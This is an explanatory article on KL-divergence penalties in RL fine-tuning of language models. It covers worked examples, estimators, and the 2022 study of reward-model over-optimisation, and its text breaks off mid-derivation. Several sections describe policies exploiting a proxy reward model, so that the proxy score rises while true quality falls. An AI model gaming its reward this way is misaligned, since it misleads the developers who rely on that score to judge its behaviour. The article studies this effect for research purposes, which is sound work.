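# KL divergence from the base model in RL fine-tuning, and whether staying close predicts better generalisation

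## What KL divergence measures and how the penalty works

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning further trains a large language model that can already produce text. The model generates responses to prompts, a scoring rule gives each response a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This adjustment also changes other aspects of the model. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far the model's behaviour has moved overall, and many training recipes subtract a multiple of it from the reward to keep the model near its starting point. One common argument for this penalty is that a model that has moved less will do better on prompts not used in training. Whether that is true depends a good deal on which divergence is measured, which prompts are tested, and what counts as better.

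In an early experiment, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gave a version of GPT-2 an excerpt from a book and had it generate the next 24 tokens. (A token is a word or a piece of a word, and GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.) A second network, the reward model, scored the continuation. It had been trained on the choices of people who picked the best of four continuations. An RL algorithm then adjusted GPT-2's weights to make well-scored continuations more probable, and this cycle was repeated for two million continuations. The researchers also kept a frozen copy of the starting model, which they used to calculate the probability that the starting model would have given to each continuation.

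RL researchers call the model being trained the policy. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The base model is the model RL starts from. It may have only been pretrained, or it may also have gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on given responses. The KL penalty is based on the policy's divergence from a frozen reference model, which is usually the base model. However, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, includes an iterative procedure that replaces the reference with the current policy at the start of each round. From the second round on, a small KL divergence from the reference no longer implies a small one from the base model.

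### The two directions of KL divergence

For a single prompt, the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is

KL(policy || reference) = Σ policy(y) · ln [ policy(y) / reference(y) ]

where the sum runs over every possible response y. In other words: draw responses from the policy, work out for each one how many times likelier the policy makes it than the reference does, and average the logarithms of those ratios. The result is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. At one nat, the ratio is about 2.7 on (geometric) average.

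Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, "yes" and "no", and every response is one word long. The reference gives each word a probability of 0.5. After some training the policy gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1. Then

KL(policy || reference) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368 nats

KL(reference || policy) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.511 nats

KL divergence depends on the order in which the two models are compared. If the base model gives "yes" and "no" equal probability and the policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.99, KL(policy || base) is 0.637 nats and KL(base || policy) is 1.614 nats. The gap widens as the policy's probability of "no" falls. When that probability reaches zero, KL(policy || base) is ln 2, about 0.693 nats, and KL(base || policy) is infinite.

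The first of these, with the policy in front, is the reverse KL, which the usual penalty uses. The second is the forward KL. Reverse KL averages over the policy's own responses, so a response that the policy has stopped producing adds almost nothing to it. It rises sharply when the policy puts probability on responses to which the reference gave almost none, as Lambert also explains in *Regularization*, a textbook chapter on the subject. Forward KL averages over the reference model's responses and grows without limit as the policy's probability for any one of them approaches zero.

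Papers use the names "forward" and "reverse" KL inconsistently. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call KL(reference || policy) the reverse KL. The order of the two arguments identifies the divergence more reliably than the adjective. The term "KL distance" is also imprecise, since a true distance would be the same in both directions.

Both formulas also apply to one prompt at a time, so any single KL figure for a trained model is an average over some collection of prompts. A policy can match the reference exactly on French poetry and still differ from it by dozens of nats on algebra.

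### The penalised objective and its optimum

The standard recipe looks for the policy that maximises

E[reward] − β · KL(policy || reference)

where E[reward] is the average reward of the policy's responses and the KL coefficient β sets how much reward one nat of divergence must earn to be worth it. Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the second term. It keeps the responses varied. It holds the policy within the range of text where the reward model's scores mean something, which guards against over-optimisation, the stage at which the score still rises while true quality falls. And in their style tasks it was part of the job description, because they asked people to judge only style and relied on the penalty for coherence and staying on topic.

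The first two reasons correspond to two halves of the formula. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, wrote the negative of the KL as the average of ln reference(y) minus ln policy(y). The first term rewards text that has high probability under the reference. The second is the policy's entropy, which rewards the policy for spreading probability over many outputs.

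The objective has an exact optimum, and the derivation is short. Define a target distribution by taking the reference model's probabilities, multiplying each by exp(reward/β), and dividing by a constant Z so that they again sum to one:

target(y) = reference(y) · exp(reward(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives reward(y) = β · ln[target(y)/reference(y)] + β · ln Z. Put that in place of the reward in the objective, and the reference model cancels:

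E[reward] − β · KL(policy || reference) = β · ln Z − β · KL(policy || target)

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when the policy equals the target. So the target is the best possible policy.

In the two-word case, suppose "yes" has a reward of 1 and "no" has a reward of 0. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of "yes" by exp(1/β). This gives "yes" a probability of 0.73 when β = 1, 0.9 when β = 0.455 (the policy from the example above), and 0.99995 when β = 0.1. At β = 0.455, the optimal policy scores 0.9 − 0.455 · 0.368 = 0.73, while a policy that always answers "yes" scores 0.68, because moving from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.1 to the expected reward but about 0.15 to the penalty. The formula also implies that a response with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability, whatever its reward.

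If a correct response earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, then as β shrinks, the optimal policy approaches the reference model with its wrong responses removed and the relative probabilities of its correct ones unchanged. The KL divergence of this distribution from the reference is ln(1/p), where p is the reference model's success rate on the prompt. A model that solves a problem one time in ten could therefore become perfect on it with a divergence of 2.3 nats, and one that solves it one time in a hundred with 4.6 nats, however long the solutions are. This is the smallest divergence possible for a policy that always succeeds, though training may produce a much larger one.

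Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, gave this optimum a probabilistic reading. The reference model is the prior: what one would expect the text to be before hearing anything about the task. The factor exp(reward/β) is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior, the prior updated on that evidence. Their own illustration makes this less abstract. Let the reward be the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and let β be 1. Then exp(reward) is just that probability, and Bayes' rule gives the distribution of texts the base model would write, conditional on their being inoffensive. A larger β makes the same evidence count for less. RL training then becomes variational inference, a standard technique that searches among the distributions a network can represent for one close to a posterior too complicated to write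 down. (The derivation assumes rewards of zero or below, so that exp(reward) can be a probability. For a reward with an upper limit this costs nothing, since subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the optimum where it was.)

This view explains what goes wrong without the penalty. A policy that only maximises reward will, at its optimum, produce only the highest-scoring response, or a handful of tied ones. Korbak and colleagues point out that this collapse would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, so the penalty does more than compensate for a bad reward.

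This interpretation describes the optimum, which real training runs may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cautions that such limiting results are only suggestive of behaviour in practice. Ziegler and colleagues could compare their policies with the optimum in one experiment, because they knew the reward function and could estimate the best reward available at each KL. After two million continuations the policies still fell well short of it, though longer training closed most of the gap. Korbak and colleagues note that in one large set of experiments reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL, which their account does not explain.

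The coefficient β sets the penalty per nat of KL, and runs with the same β can move different distances from the base model. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore set a target KL and adjusted β to reach it, raising β by up to 2% per update when the KL was above the target and lowering it by up to 2% when the KL was below it. Their targets were 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 nats for cheerful writing.

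### Whole responses and single tokens

A language model generates a response one token at a time, and the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The logarithm of a product is a sum. So the log-ratio between policy and reference for a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios at its tokens, and averaging over the policy's responses gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

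sequence KL = E[ Σₜ KL( policy(· | prompt, earlier tokens) || reference(· | prompt, earlier tokens) ) ]

Each term in the sum compares two distributions over the next token. Tang and Munos also write sequence KL as the expected sum of the token-level divergences. The expectation is needed because the earlier tokens are sampled from the policy.

A large change in the policy adds little to the sequence KL if it occurs in a context the policy rarely reaches. Suppose responses in the toy example are now two words long, and the reference gives each word a probability of 0.5 at both positions. The policy opens with "yes" 90% of the time. After "yes" it matches the reference, but after "no" it continues with "yes" 99% of the time. The first position adds 0.368 nats. At the second position, the divergence is zero after "yes" and 0.637 nats after "no". The policy opens with "no" only 10% of the time,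 so the second position adds 0.064 nats, and the sequence KL is 0.432 nats.

Many papers report an average over tokens instead of a sum, so the same reported value corresponds to a larger total for a longer response. A per-token KL of 0.01 nats is a sequence KL of 1 nat for a response of 100 tokens and 50 nats for one of 5,000. The 10-nat target that Ziegler and colleagues used for 24-token responses is about 0.42 nats per token, but over a 5,000-token chain of mathematical reasoning it would be 0.002. Adding tokens on which the two models agree also lowers the average without changing the sum. If a 100-token answer has diverged by 5 nats, or 0.05 per token, adding 400 such tokens lowers the per-token KL to 0.01 while the sequence KL stays at 5.

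Even "the average over tokens" is ambiguous when responses differ in length. Suppose one response has 10 tokens and a total of 1 nat, and another has 990 tokens and a total of 9.9 nats. Averaging within each response and then across the two gives 0.055 nats per token, while pooling all 1,000 tokens gives 0.011. Training code uses both conventions. *DeepSeekMath* divides each response's terms by that response's length, while *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch. In the *DeepSeekMath* formula, the division applies to both the reward term and the penalty, so it doesn't change the trade-off between them within a response, but it gives each token of a long response less weight than each token of a short one.

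### Estimating the divergence and applying the penalty

Nobody computes the sequence KL exactly. With GPT-2's vocabulary there are roughly 10¹¹³ possible continuations of 24 tokens, and the definition sums over all of them. What a training program has is a sample of the policy's responses, along with the probability that each model gave to every token in them. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a short blog post that much of the field's code now follows, compared several ways to turn such samples into an estimate. Two are common in RL fine-tuning. Write r for the ratio reference/policy at the sampled token. Then

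k1 = ln(policy/reference) = −ln r

k3 = r − 1 − ln r

The first is simply the quantity whose average defines the KL, so its own average is right by construction. The trouble is that single values swing widely and can be negative, although the KL itself never is. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* makes the same complaint about the simple estimate for whole responses. The second adds r − 1. Over the policy's own samples r averages exactly 1, so the addition leaves the mean where it was. And since ln r never exceeds r − 1, k3 is never negative. In the one-word example:

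| Sampled word | Policy's probability | r | k1 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.9 | 0.556 | 0.588 | 0.143 |
| no | 0.1 | 5 | −1.609 | 2.391 |
| Average | | 1 | 0.368 | 0.368 |

k3 is less noisy than k1, at least when the two models are close. Schulman tested both on pairs of bell curves. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k3. When the true KL was 0.5, the figures were 2 and 1.7. In the two-word example above, k3 is, if anything, slightly noisier than k1. According to PyTorch's documentation for *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 averages to the true KL only if the tokens are sampled from the policy itself. With tokens from any other source, it still estimates a nonnegative divergence, but not the KL in either direction. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) lists a third option, which is to sum over the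 full vocabulary at each position. This gives the exact token-level divergence at that position, though the text before it is still sampled.

The program can then use the estimate in either the reward or the loss, the function whose gradient with respect to the weights drives each update. Ziegler and colleagues put it in the reward. They subtracted β · k1 from each response's score, and the RL algorithm treated the result like any other score. When the penalty is spread over tokens, each token receives its own penalty, and the reward model's score is added at the end. *DeepSeekMath* instead added a k3 penalty to the loss as part of GRPO, an RL method that scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. This kept KL terms out of the comparison between responses. The two placements express the same objective in theory, but their updates differ in practice, and an estimate with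 the right average can still produce a biased gradient.

### From melodies to verifiable rewards

This method predates large language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on existing melodies, froze one copy, and used RL to teach another copy some rules of music theory while penalising divergence from the frozen one. They did the same for strings that encode drug-like molecules. (Lambert dates the penalty to dialogue agents, which seems to be a slip, as this paper tested no dialogue.) The concern in both cases was that hand-written rules capture only a fraction of what makes a melody or molecule good, and that unrestrained RL would overwrite the rest of what the network had learned in pretraining. In 2019, Jaques and colleagues applied the method to dialogue, training chat models on signs of approval in recorded conversations, such as positive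 sentiment and longer chats. Those models learned from a fixed batch of data and could not test new responses, so the penalty was also needed to keep them close to responses for which there was some evidence.

Ziegler and colleagues then combined the penalty with a reward model trained on human comparisons, which became the pattern for RL from human feedback. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT used k1. *DeepSeekMath* switched to k3 in the loss, with β set to 0.04, but kept a learned reward model.

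The next change was to use verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check. In the experiments of Shah and colleagues, the check is whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one. With no reward model for the policy to drift away from, one of the original reasons for the penalty is much weaker. Lambert's *Lecture 10* lists recent recipes for reasoning models and tool-using agents that drop the penalty altogether, including those of the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. In a recipe for terminal agents that Lambert helped to develop, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version sets β to zero. These recipes still limit how far the policy may move from the slightly older version of itself that generated the current batch of responses, but many small steps can add up to a large distance from the base model. Researchers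 can still measure the KL when β = 0. Lambert shows the log of one such run, in which the divergence from the reference rises and then fluctuates while the reward climbs.

### Three meanings of "generalises better"

The penalised objective includes only the training prompts, and its optimum for each prompt is independent of the others. A policy that could set its probabilities separately for each prompt would therefore have no reason to depart from the base model on unseen prompts. A neural network cannot do this because it uses the same weights for every prompt, so the effect of training on unseen prompts has to be measured by experiment. These experiments test at least three different things under the name "generalisation".

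The narrowest test uses new prompts from the training task, so a policy that had only memorised its training answers would fail it. Shah and colleagues trained on 7,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and tested on held-out problems from the same collection.

A wider test uses prompts from other tasks. The same models also answered college-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Papers vary a lot in how different these tasks are from the training tasks. *DeepSeekMath* trained on questions related to two English benchmarks and classed all its remaining benchmarks as out-of-domain, although they also test mathematics. Scores on two Chinese ones rose from 73.2% to 79.6% and from 84.6% to 88.8%. Other researchers keep the task and change a rule. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) with a card game in which the face cards count as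 10 during training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test.

The third meaning is retention, which is whether the policy can still do what the base model could do before RL. Losing that ability is called forgetting. Retention is judged by comparison with the base model's own score, and one test set can measure both transfer and retention. In another experiment by Chu and colleagues, the model navigated streets from written directions, and the rule change replaced compass directions with left and right. Before the RL or SFT being compared, the model already got 80.8% of steps right under the changed rule. RL raised this to 91.8%, which is transfer, while SFT lowered it to 1.3%, which is forgetting.

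If the reverse KL divergence on an old task's prompts is zero, the policy's responses to them have the same distribution as before fine-tuning, so by definition it has forgotten nothing on those prompts. But training logs normally record the KL on the training prompts, and nothing in the definition of KL links that value to performance on a different task, or even on new problems of the same kind.

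## Gold reward and KL distance in the 2022 over-optimisation study

The best-known evidence that distance from the base model matters comes from experiments in which policies moved too far and got worse. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model built from human comparisons and varying the KL coefficient. People then compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Policies that had moved a little from the starting model wrote better summaries than it did. As policies moved further from it, people liked their summaries less and less, while the reward model kept predicting improvement. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

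In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges, because fitting a curve takes many judgements and human ones are expensive. This let them measure "true" quality at as many points as they liked and fit formulas relating it to KL.

### A reward model in place of human judges

The gold reward in the study is the score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT. Gao and colleagues collected pairs of responses to the same prompts and always labelled the one with the higher gold reward as better. They set aside 10,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Each of these proxy models learned to predict the gold model's rankings from a limited number of examples, much as an ordinary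 reward model learns to predict people's.

The main policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human demonstrations. The base model is therefore an SFT model, and all KL distances in the results are KL(policy || base). The prompts were instructions for a broad range of tasks.

The researchers optimised against each proxy using RL with PPO and using best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. They set the KL penalty to zero in every RL experiment except the one that tested the penalty. Best-of-n changes no weights, but the selected responses follow a different distribution from the base model's, so this method also has a KL divergence. To make scores comparable, the researchers shifted each reward so that the base model averages zero and scaled the gold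 reward to a variance of one.

The paper gives the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 samples was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 1,000 was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, with a proxy reward of 0.95 and a gold reward of 0.55. Gold reward is this erratic on single questions, and the smooth curves appear only when it is averaged over many questions.

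The gold model preferred the pothole to the sponge, so the gold reward is itself a flawed measure of quality. Gao and colleagues call this the study's main limitation, since their experiments do not capture any mismatch between the labels and what people want. In the 2023 published version, they add that the method gives only a lower bound on over-optimisation, and that the underestimate probably worsens as the proxy approaches the gold model in size.

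### The KL divergence of the best of n samples

For best-of-n, a short calculation gives the KL. Rank all possible responses by proxy reward, and let u be the share of the base model's probability that lies below a given response. For a single sample, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 samples must all rank lower. That density is also the factor by which best-of-n makes a response likelier than the base model does. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected responses. The average of ln u over those responses is −1/n, so

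KL(best-of-n || base) = ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the base model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.91 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.00 nats for n = 60,000. Sixty times as many samples add only about four nats, so best-of-n can't reach large divergences.

The calculation assumes that the n samples are all different. If there are only two possible responses, each with probability 0.5, best-of-n cannot diverge from the base model by more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound and that it exceeds the true value by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely response. At n = 1,000, this bound guarantees an error below 0.1 nats if no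 response has a probability above 1 in 20 million, a condition that long responses meet more easily than very short ones.

### Two curves in the square root of KL

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against d = √KL(policy || base). They took the square root from Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), who had noticed in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reward in their RL runs rose roughly in proportion to √KL. Bai and colleagues explained that when a policy changes slightly, its expected reward changes in proportion to the size of the change, but its KL from the starting point grows with the square of that size. In the two-word example, if "yes" earns a reward of 1, raising its probability from 0.5 to 0.55 gains 0.05 in expected reward at a KL of 0.005 nats, while raising it to 0.6 gains 0.10 at a KL of 0.020 nats.

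If that were the whole story, gold reward would be a straight line in d. The curves that fitted the data bend downwards:

Best-of-n: gold reward = d · (α − β · d)

RL: gold reward = d · (α − β · ln d)

α and β are constants fitted to the data, with different values for the two methods and for different proxies. Roughly, α determines how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β determines how soon it starts to fall. This β is not the KL coefficient, which was zero in nearly all of these runs.

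The researchers found both formulas by trial and error, so how well they predict new data matters more than usual. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The test of the RL formula was weaker. They extrapolated it from low KLs to higher ones, but they had already seen the higher-KL data when they chose it. The RL formula also can't be right near the origin, where its slope is infinite. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) makes the slope finite, but the resulting curve extrapolated much worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that the RL formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

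The peak of each curve is where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β), with a gold reward of α²/(4β)

For RL, the slope is α − β − β · ln d, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gold reward of β · d

A caption in the 2022 paper gives α/2β as the maximum best-of-n score, but α/2β is the value of d at which the score peaks. Past the peak, the gold reward falls back to the base model's level at twice the peak's d for best-of-n and e times the peak's d for RL, or 4 times and about 7.4 times the peak's KL.

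Suppose, purely for illustration, that α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.24 for RL. The curves then give:

| KL (nats) | d | n needed for best-of-n | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 3 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 4 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.07 |
| 20.1 | 4.48 | 1.5 billion | −0.54 | 1.08 |

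Gold reward peaks at a KL distance of 4 nats with best-of-n and 20.1 nats with RL. The RL curve is very flat around its peak and then falls slowly. Gold reward is still 0.81 at 64 nats and reaches zero only at 148 nats.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave better results. With the policy and the amount of data fixed, Gao and colleagues found that a single value of α fitted the RL runs for all proxy sizes, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Small changes in β have a large effect because the KL at the peak depends exponentially on α/β. In the example above, lowering β from 0.24 to 0.20 moves the RL peak from 20 nats to 55 and raises the gold reward there from 1.08 to 1.48. So at a KL where one policy is already deteriorating, another trained against a better proxy can still be well short of its peak.

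More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, though α and β did not follow as clean a trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons left the gold reward unchanged, while training once on 8,000 improved it substantially. The study has no formula for how far a given amount of data lets a policy move from the base model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) try to provide one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

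Policy size made less difference than the researchers expected. They compared the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. A more capable model might have been expected to exploit the proxy's mistakes sooner. The researchers acknowledge that two sizes are a small sample.

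### Goodhart's law as an explanation

Gao and colleagues present over-optimisation as a case of Goodhart's law from economics: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They use Manheim and Garrabrant's (2018) classification of the ways this can happen.

The mildest is regressional. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent random noise. Selecting responses with a high proxy reward then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. If both are normally distributed, the expected gain in gold reward is the gain in proxy reward multiplied by

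Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, half of the apparent improvement in proxy reward is real. More optimisation still increases gold reward, so noise of this kind can't make it decline.

The 2022 version of the paper points to extremal Goodhart to explain the decline: optimisation takes the responses out of the range where the proxy was accurate. In its example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when more text no longer helps. The authors expected this effect to account for most of the β term, but ran no experiment to isolate it. The published version drops this explanation and keeps the discussion of regressional Goodhart.

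If the extremal account is right, it explains why KL from the base model should matter at all. The proxy reward model learned from responses sampled before RL, and the policy's responses resemble those less as it moves away from the base model. The harm would come from distance from the reward model's training data, with which distance from the base model is only correlated.

The two come apart if developers collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model partway through. Gao and colleagues worked out what their RL curve implies for this. Split a total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model. Each round covers d/k and contributes (d/k) · (α − β · ln(d/k)), and adding up the k rounds gives

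gold reward = d · (α − β · ln d + β · ln k)

Retraining the reward model thus adds β · d · ln k to the gold reward. In the example, four rounds that end at the same 20 nats are predicted to reach a gold reward of 2.57 instead of 1.08. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, and it must fail for very large k. But it suggests that the same KL from the base model can be harmful or harmless depending on how recently the reward model was retrained.

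### KL growth and the effect of the penalty

In RL runs with no KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d, the square root of KL, grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. This makes a single unpenalised run hard to interpret, because gold reward plotted against d looks much like gold reward plotted against steps. The decline in gold reward could in principle have more to do with long training than with distance.

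In the penalty experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the KL coefficient, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. With a stronger penalty, the policy needed more steps to reach a given KL, and at high coefficients KL levelled off. But when they plotted gold reward against KL, the curves for all the coefficients overlapped. In this setting, gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved, regardless of how many steps it had taken, which is the study's strongest evidence for KL as a guide to over-optimisation.

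This result is also evidence against the penalty. If the curves overlap, a run without a penalty passes through every combination of KL and gold reward that a penalised run can reach, so stopping it at the right point gives the same result. Gao and colleagues therefore describe the penalty's effect as similar to early stopping. The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given KL, as expected in theory, since the optimum of the penalised objective has the highest possible proxy reward for its KL. But gold reward did not increase with it, so the gap between proxy and gold was larger than without the penalty.

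This means that penalised and early-stopped policies differ even when they have the same KL and gold reward. Leo Gao guessed in an online discussion of the paper that the many additional steps in the penalised runs "do something weird". A commenter pointed out that the result can't hold for very good proxies, because if the proxy were nearly identical to the gold model, more proxy reward at a given KL would also mean more gold reward. Gao was less confident in this result than in the rest of the paper. The team had seen it in other environments, but had some evidence that other training settings would change it.

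Even without a KL penalty, PPO's limit on the size of each update indirectly slows the drift from the base model. This limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, and the authors write that they do not know why.

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL, which is the opposite of what Gao and colleagues observed. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), tuning the KL coefficient did improve PPO's gold reward. That alone does not contradict the early-stopping result, because a run whose penalty keeps the policy near its peak gold reward will beat one that continues past the peak. Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of only 0.001. Their KL typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward,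 and they thought it might be unnecessary. In theory, a KL penalty also gives no protection against the heavy-tailed reward errors studied in *Catastrophic Goodhart*.

### Equal KL, different behaviour

With RL, the gold reward rose and then fell over a much larger KL distance than with best-of-n. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier found a similar difference. In their study, people rated summaries from an RL policy and a best-of-n policy about equally when the two had the same average proxy reward, but the RL policy was farther from the supervised model. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to how the methods work. Best-of-n only searches among responses that the base model already produces, and its KL grows roughly with ln n. In RL, each update starts from the policy that the last one produced, so the changes accumulate.

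When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, although RL began with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward and then peaked at a higher gold reward. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare how much different algorithms have optimised. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* makes the same point in the phrase "not all nats are equal". In the illustrative table, a KL of 9 nats is well past the peak for best-of-n and well short of it for RL. So if two models produced by different algorithms have KLs of 5 and 15 nats, those values alone don't show which is closer to over-optimisation.

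KL can also be misleading when comparing policies trained with the same algorithm. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2022 that some changes to a policy raise the KL without raising either the proxy or the gold reward, though the published version says only that such changes may exist. Suppose a response contains 50 places where the base model chooses at random between two equally good phrasings, and the policy learns always to use the first. This adds 50 · ln 2, or about 35 nats, to the KL without making the responses better or worse.

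Conversely, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal within a small KL budget. Suppose a policy matches the base model on all but one prompt in a thousand. On that prompt, it always gives a response that the base model had a one-in-a-million chance of giving. The KL on that prompt is 13.8 nats, but the average over all prompts is 0.014. That average would barely register in a training log even if the response were disastrous, so a low average KL doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

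### From reward error to unseen prompts

None of these experiments tests whether staying close to the base model makes a policy do better on new prompts. Gao and colleagues varied how wrong the reward was by changing the proxy reward model's size and training data. All the prompts came from the same InstructGPT environment, and they did not vary how much the test prompts differed from the training prompts. They measured whether gains in proxy reward were also gains in gold reward, not whether the policy transferred to new problems or retained old abilities.

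Lambert's textbook explicitly distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on held-out ones, as measured by the same metric. An over-optimised model really has become better at earning the proxy reward, but that reward was never quite the right metric. Lambert's *Lecture 9* calls over-optimisation a measurement problem rather than a generalisation problem.

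Gao and colleagues connect over-optimisation to generalisation only once in the 2022 paper, in the section on related work. They write that overfitting can be thought of as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite set of samples and the real objective includes generalisation. In RL on mathematics problems with an automatic checker, the proxy would be the success rate on the training problems, and the gold reward would be the success rate on all problems of that kind. Even if each individual reward is accurate, the average over a few thousand problems is only a proxy for the average over all of them.

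That is a fair description of overfitting, and it gives a reason to expect that training success will at some point overstate success elsewhere, but it doesn't imply that KL predicts when. The fitted curves describe a different special case of Goodhart's law, in which the error is in a reward model. Two instances of the law can depend on distance from the base model in quite different ways, as best-of-n and RL do even with the same proxies.

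The mechanism does not carry over either, because a program that compares a final answer with the known one works equally well whether the policy is 1 nat or 50 nats from the base model. KL on the training prompts also does not separate learning from memorising. The smallest KL at which a policy can always solve a problem depends only on the base model's success rate, so it is the same whether the policy has learned a general method or memorised each problem's answer, even though only the general method will help on new problems.

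A change of prompts can make predictions about reward inaccurate. Bai and colleagues used their preference model (their name for a reward model) to predict how crowdworkers would rate successive versions of a policy, and the predictions were much too optimistic. For the predictions, each version wrote only the final response in a conversation that other models had produced, whereas in the human tests, the models being compared wrote every response. When the researchers applied the same preference model to the crowdworkers' actual conversations, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared, so the difference in prompts explained part of what had looked like a failure of the reward. They did not examine whether versions with a lower KL were less affected.

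Later papers have used the 2022 study to support broader claims. Beirami and colleagues cite it, along with two other papers, for the statement that a small KL implies that the reference model's capabilities are largely preserved, but Gao and colleagues tested no capabilities beyond what the gold reward measures. *e3* (2025) credits prior work with the view that a model which deviates less from its base generalises better on unseen prompts, and applies this view to reasoning models trained on number puzzles and multiplication. A program can check the answers to those tasks exactly, so they largely avoid the kind of reward error that makes the gold reward fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

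## Reward errors, preference data and the size of a safe KL budget

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed a formula that links the useful KL to the amount of preference data. Let M be the number of comparisons behind the reward model, and let K be the KL budget, the largest average of KL(policy || base) that the developer will accept. The greatest possible gain in gold reward over the base model then grows roughly as

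√min(log M, K)

Moving further from the base model can help until K exceeds log M, after which only more data can help.

### The largest gain from K nats

The K half of the law follows from the penalised objective. For any coefficient β, a policy's average reward minus β times its KL cannot exceed β · ln Z, the value at the optimum. So a policy with a KL of at most K satisfies

average reward ≤ β · K + β · ln Z

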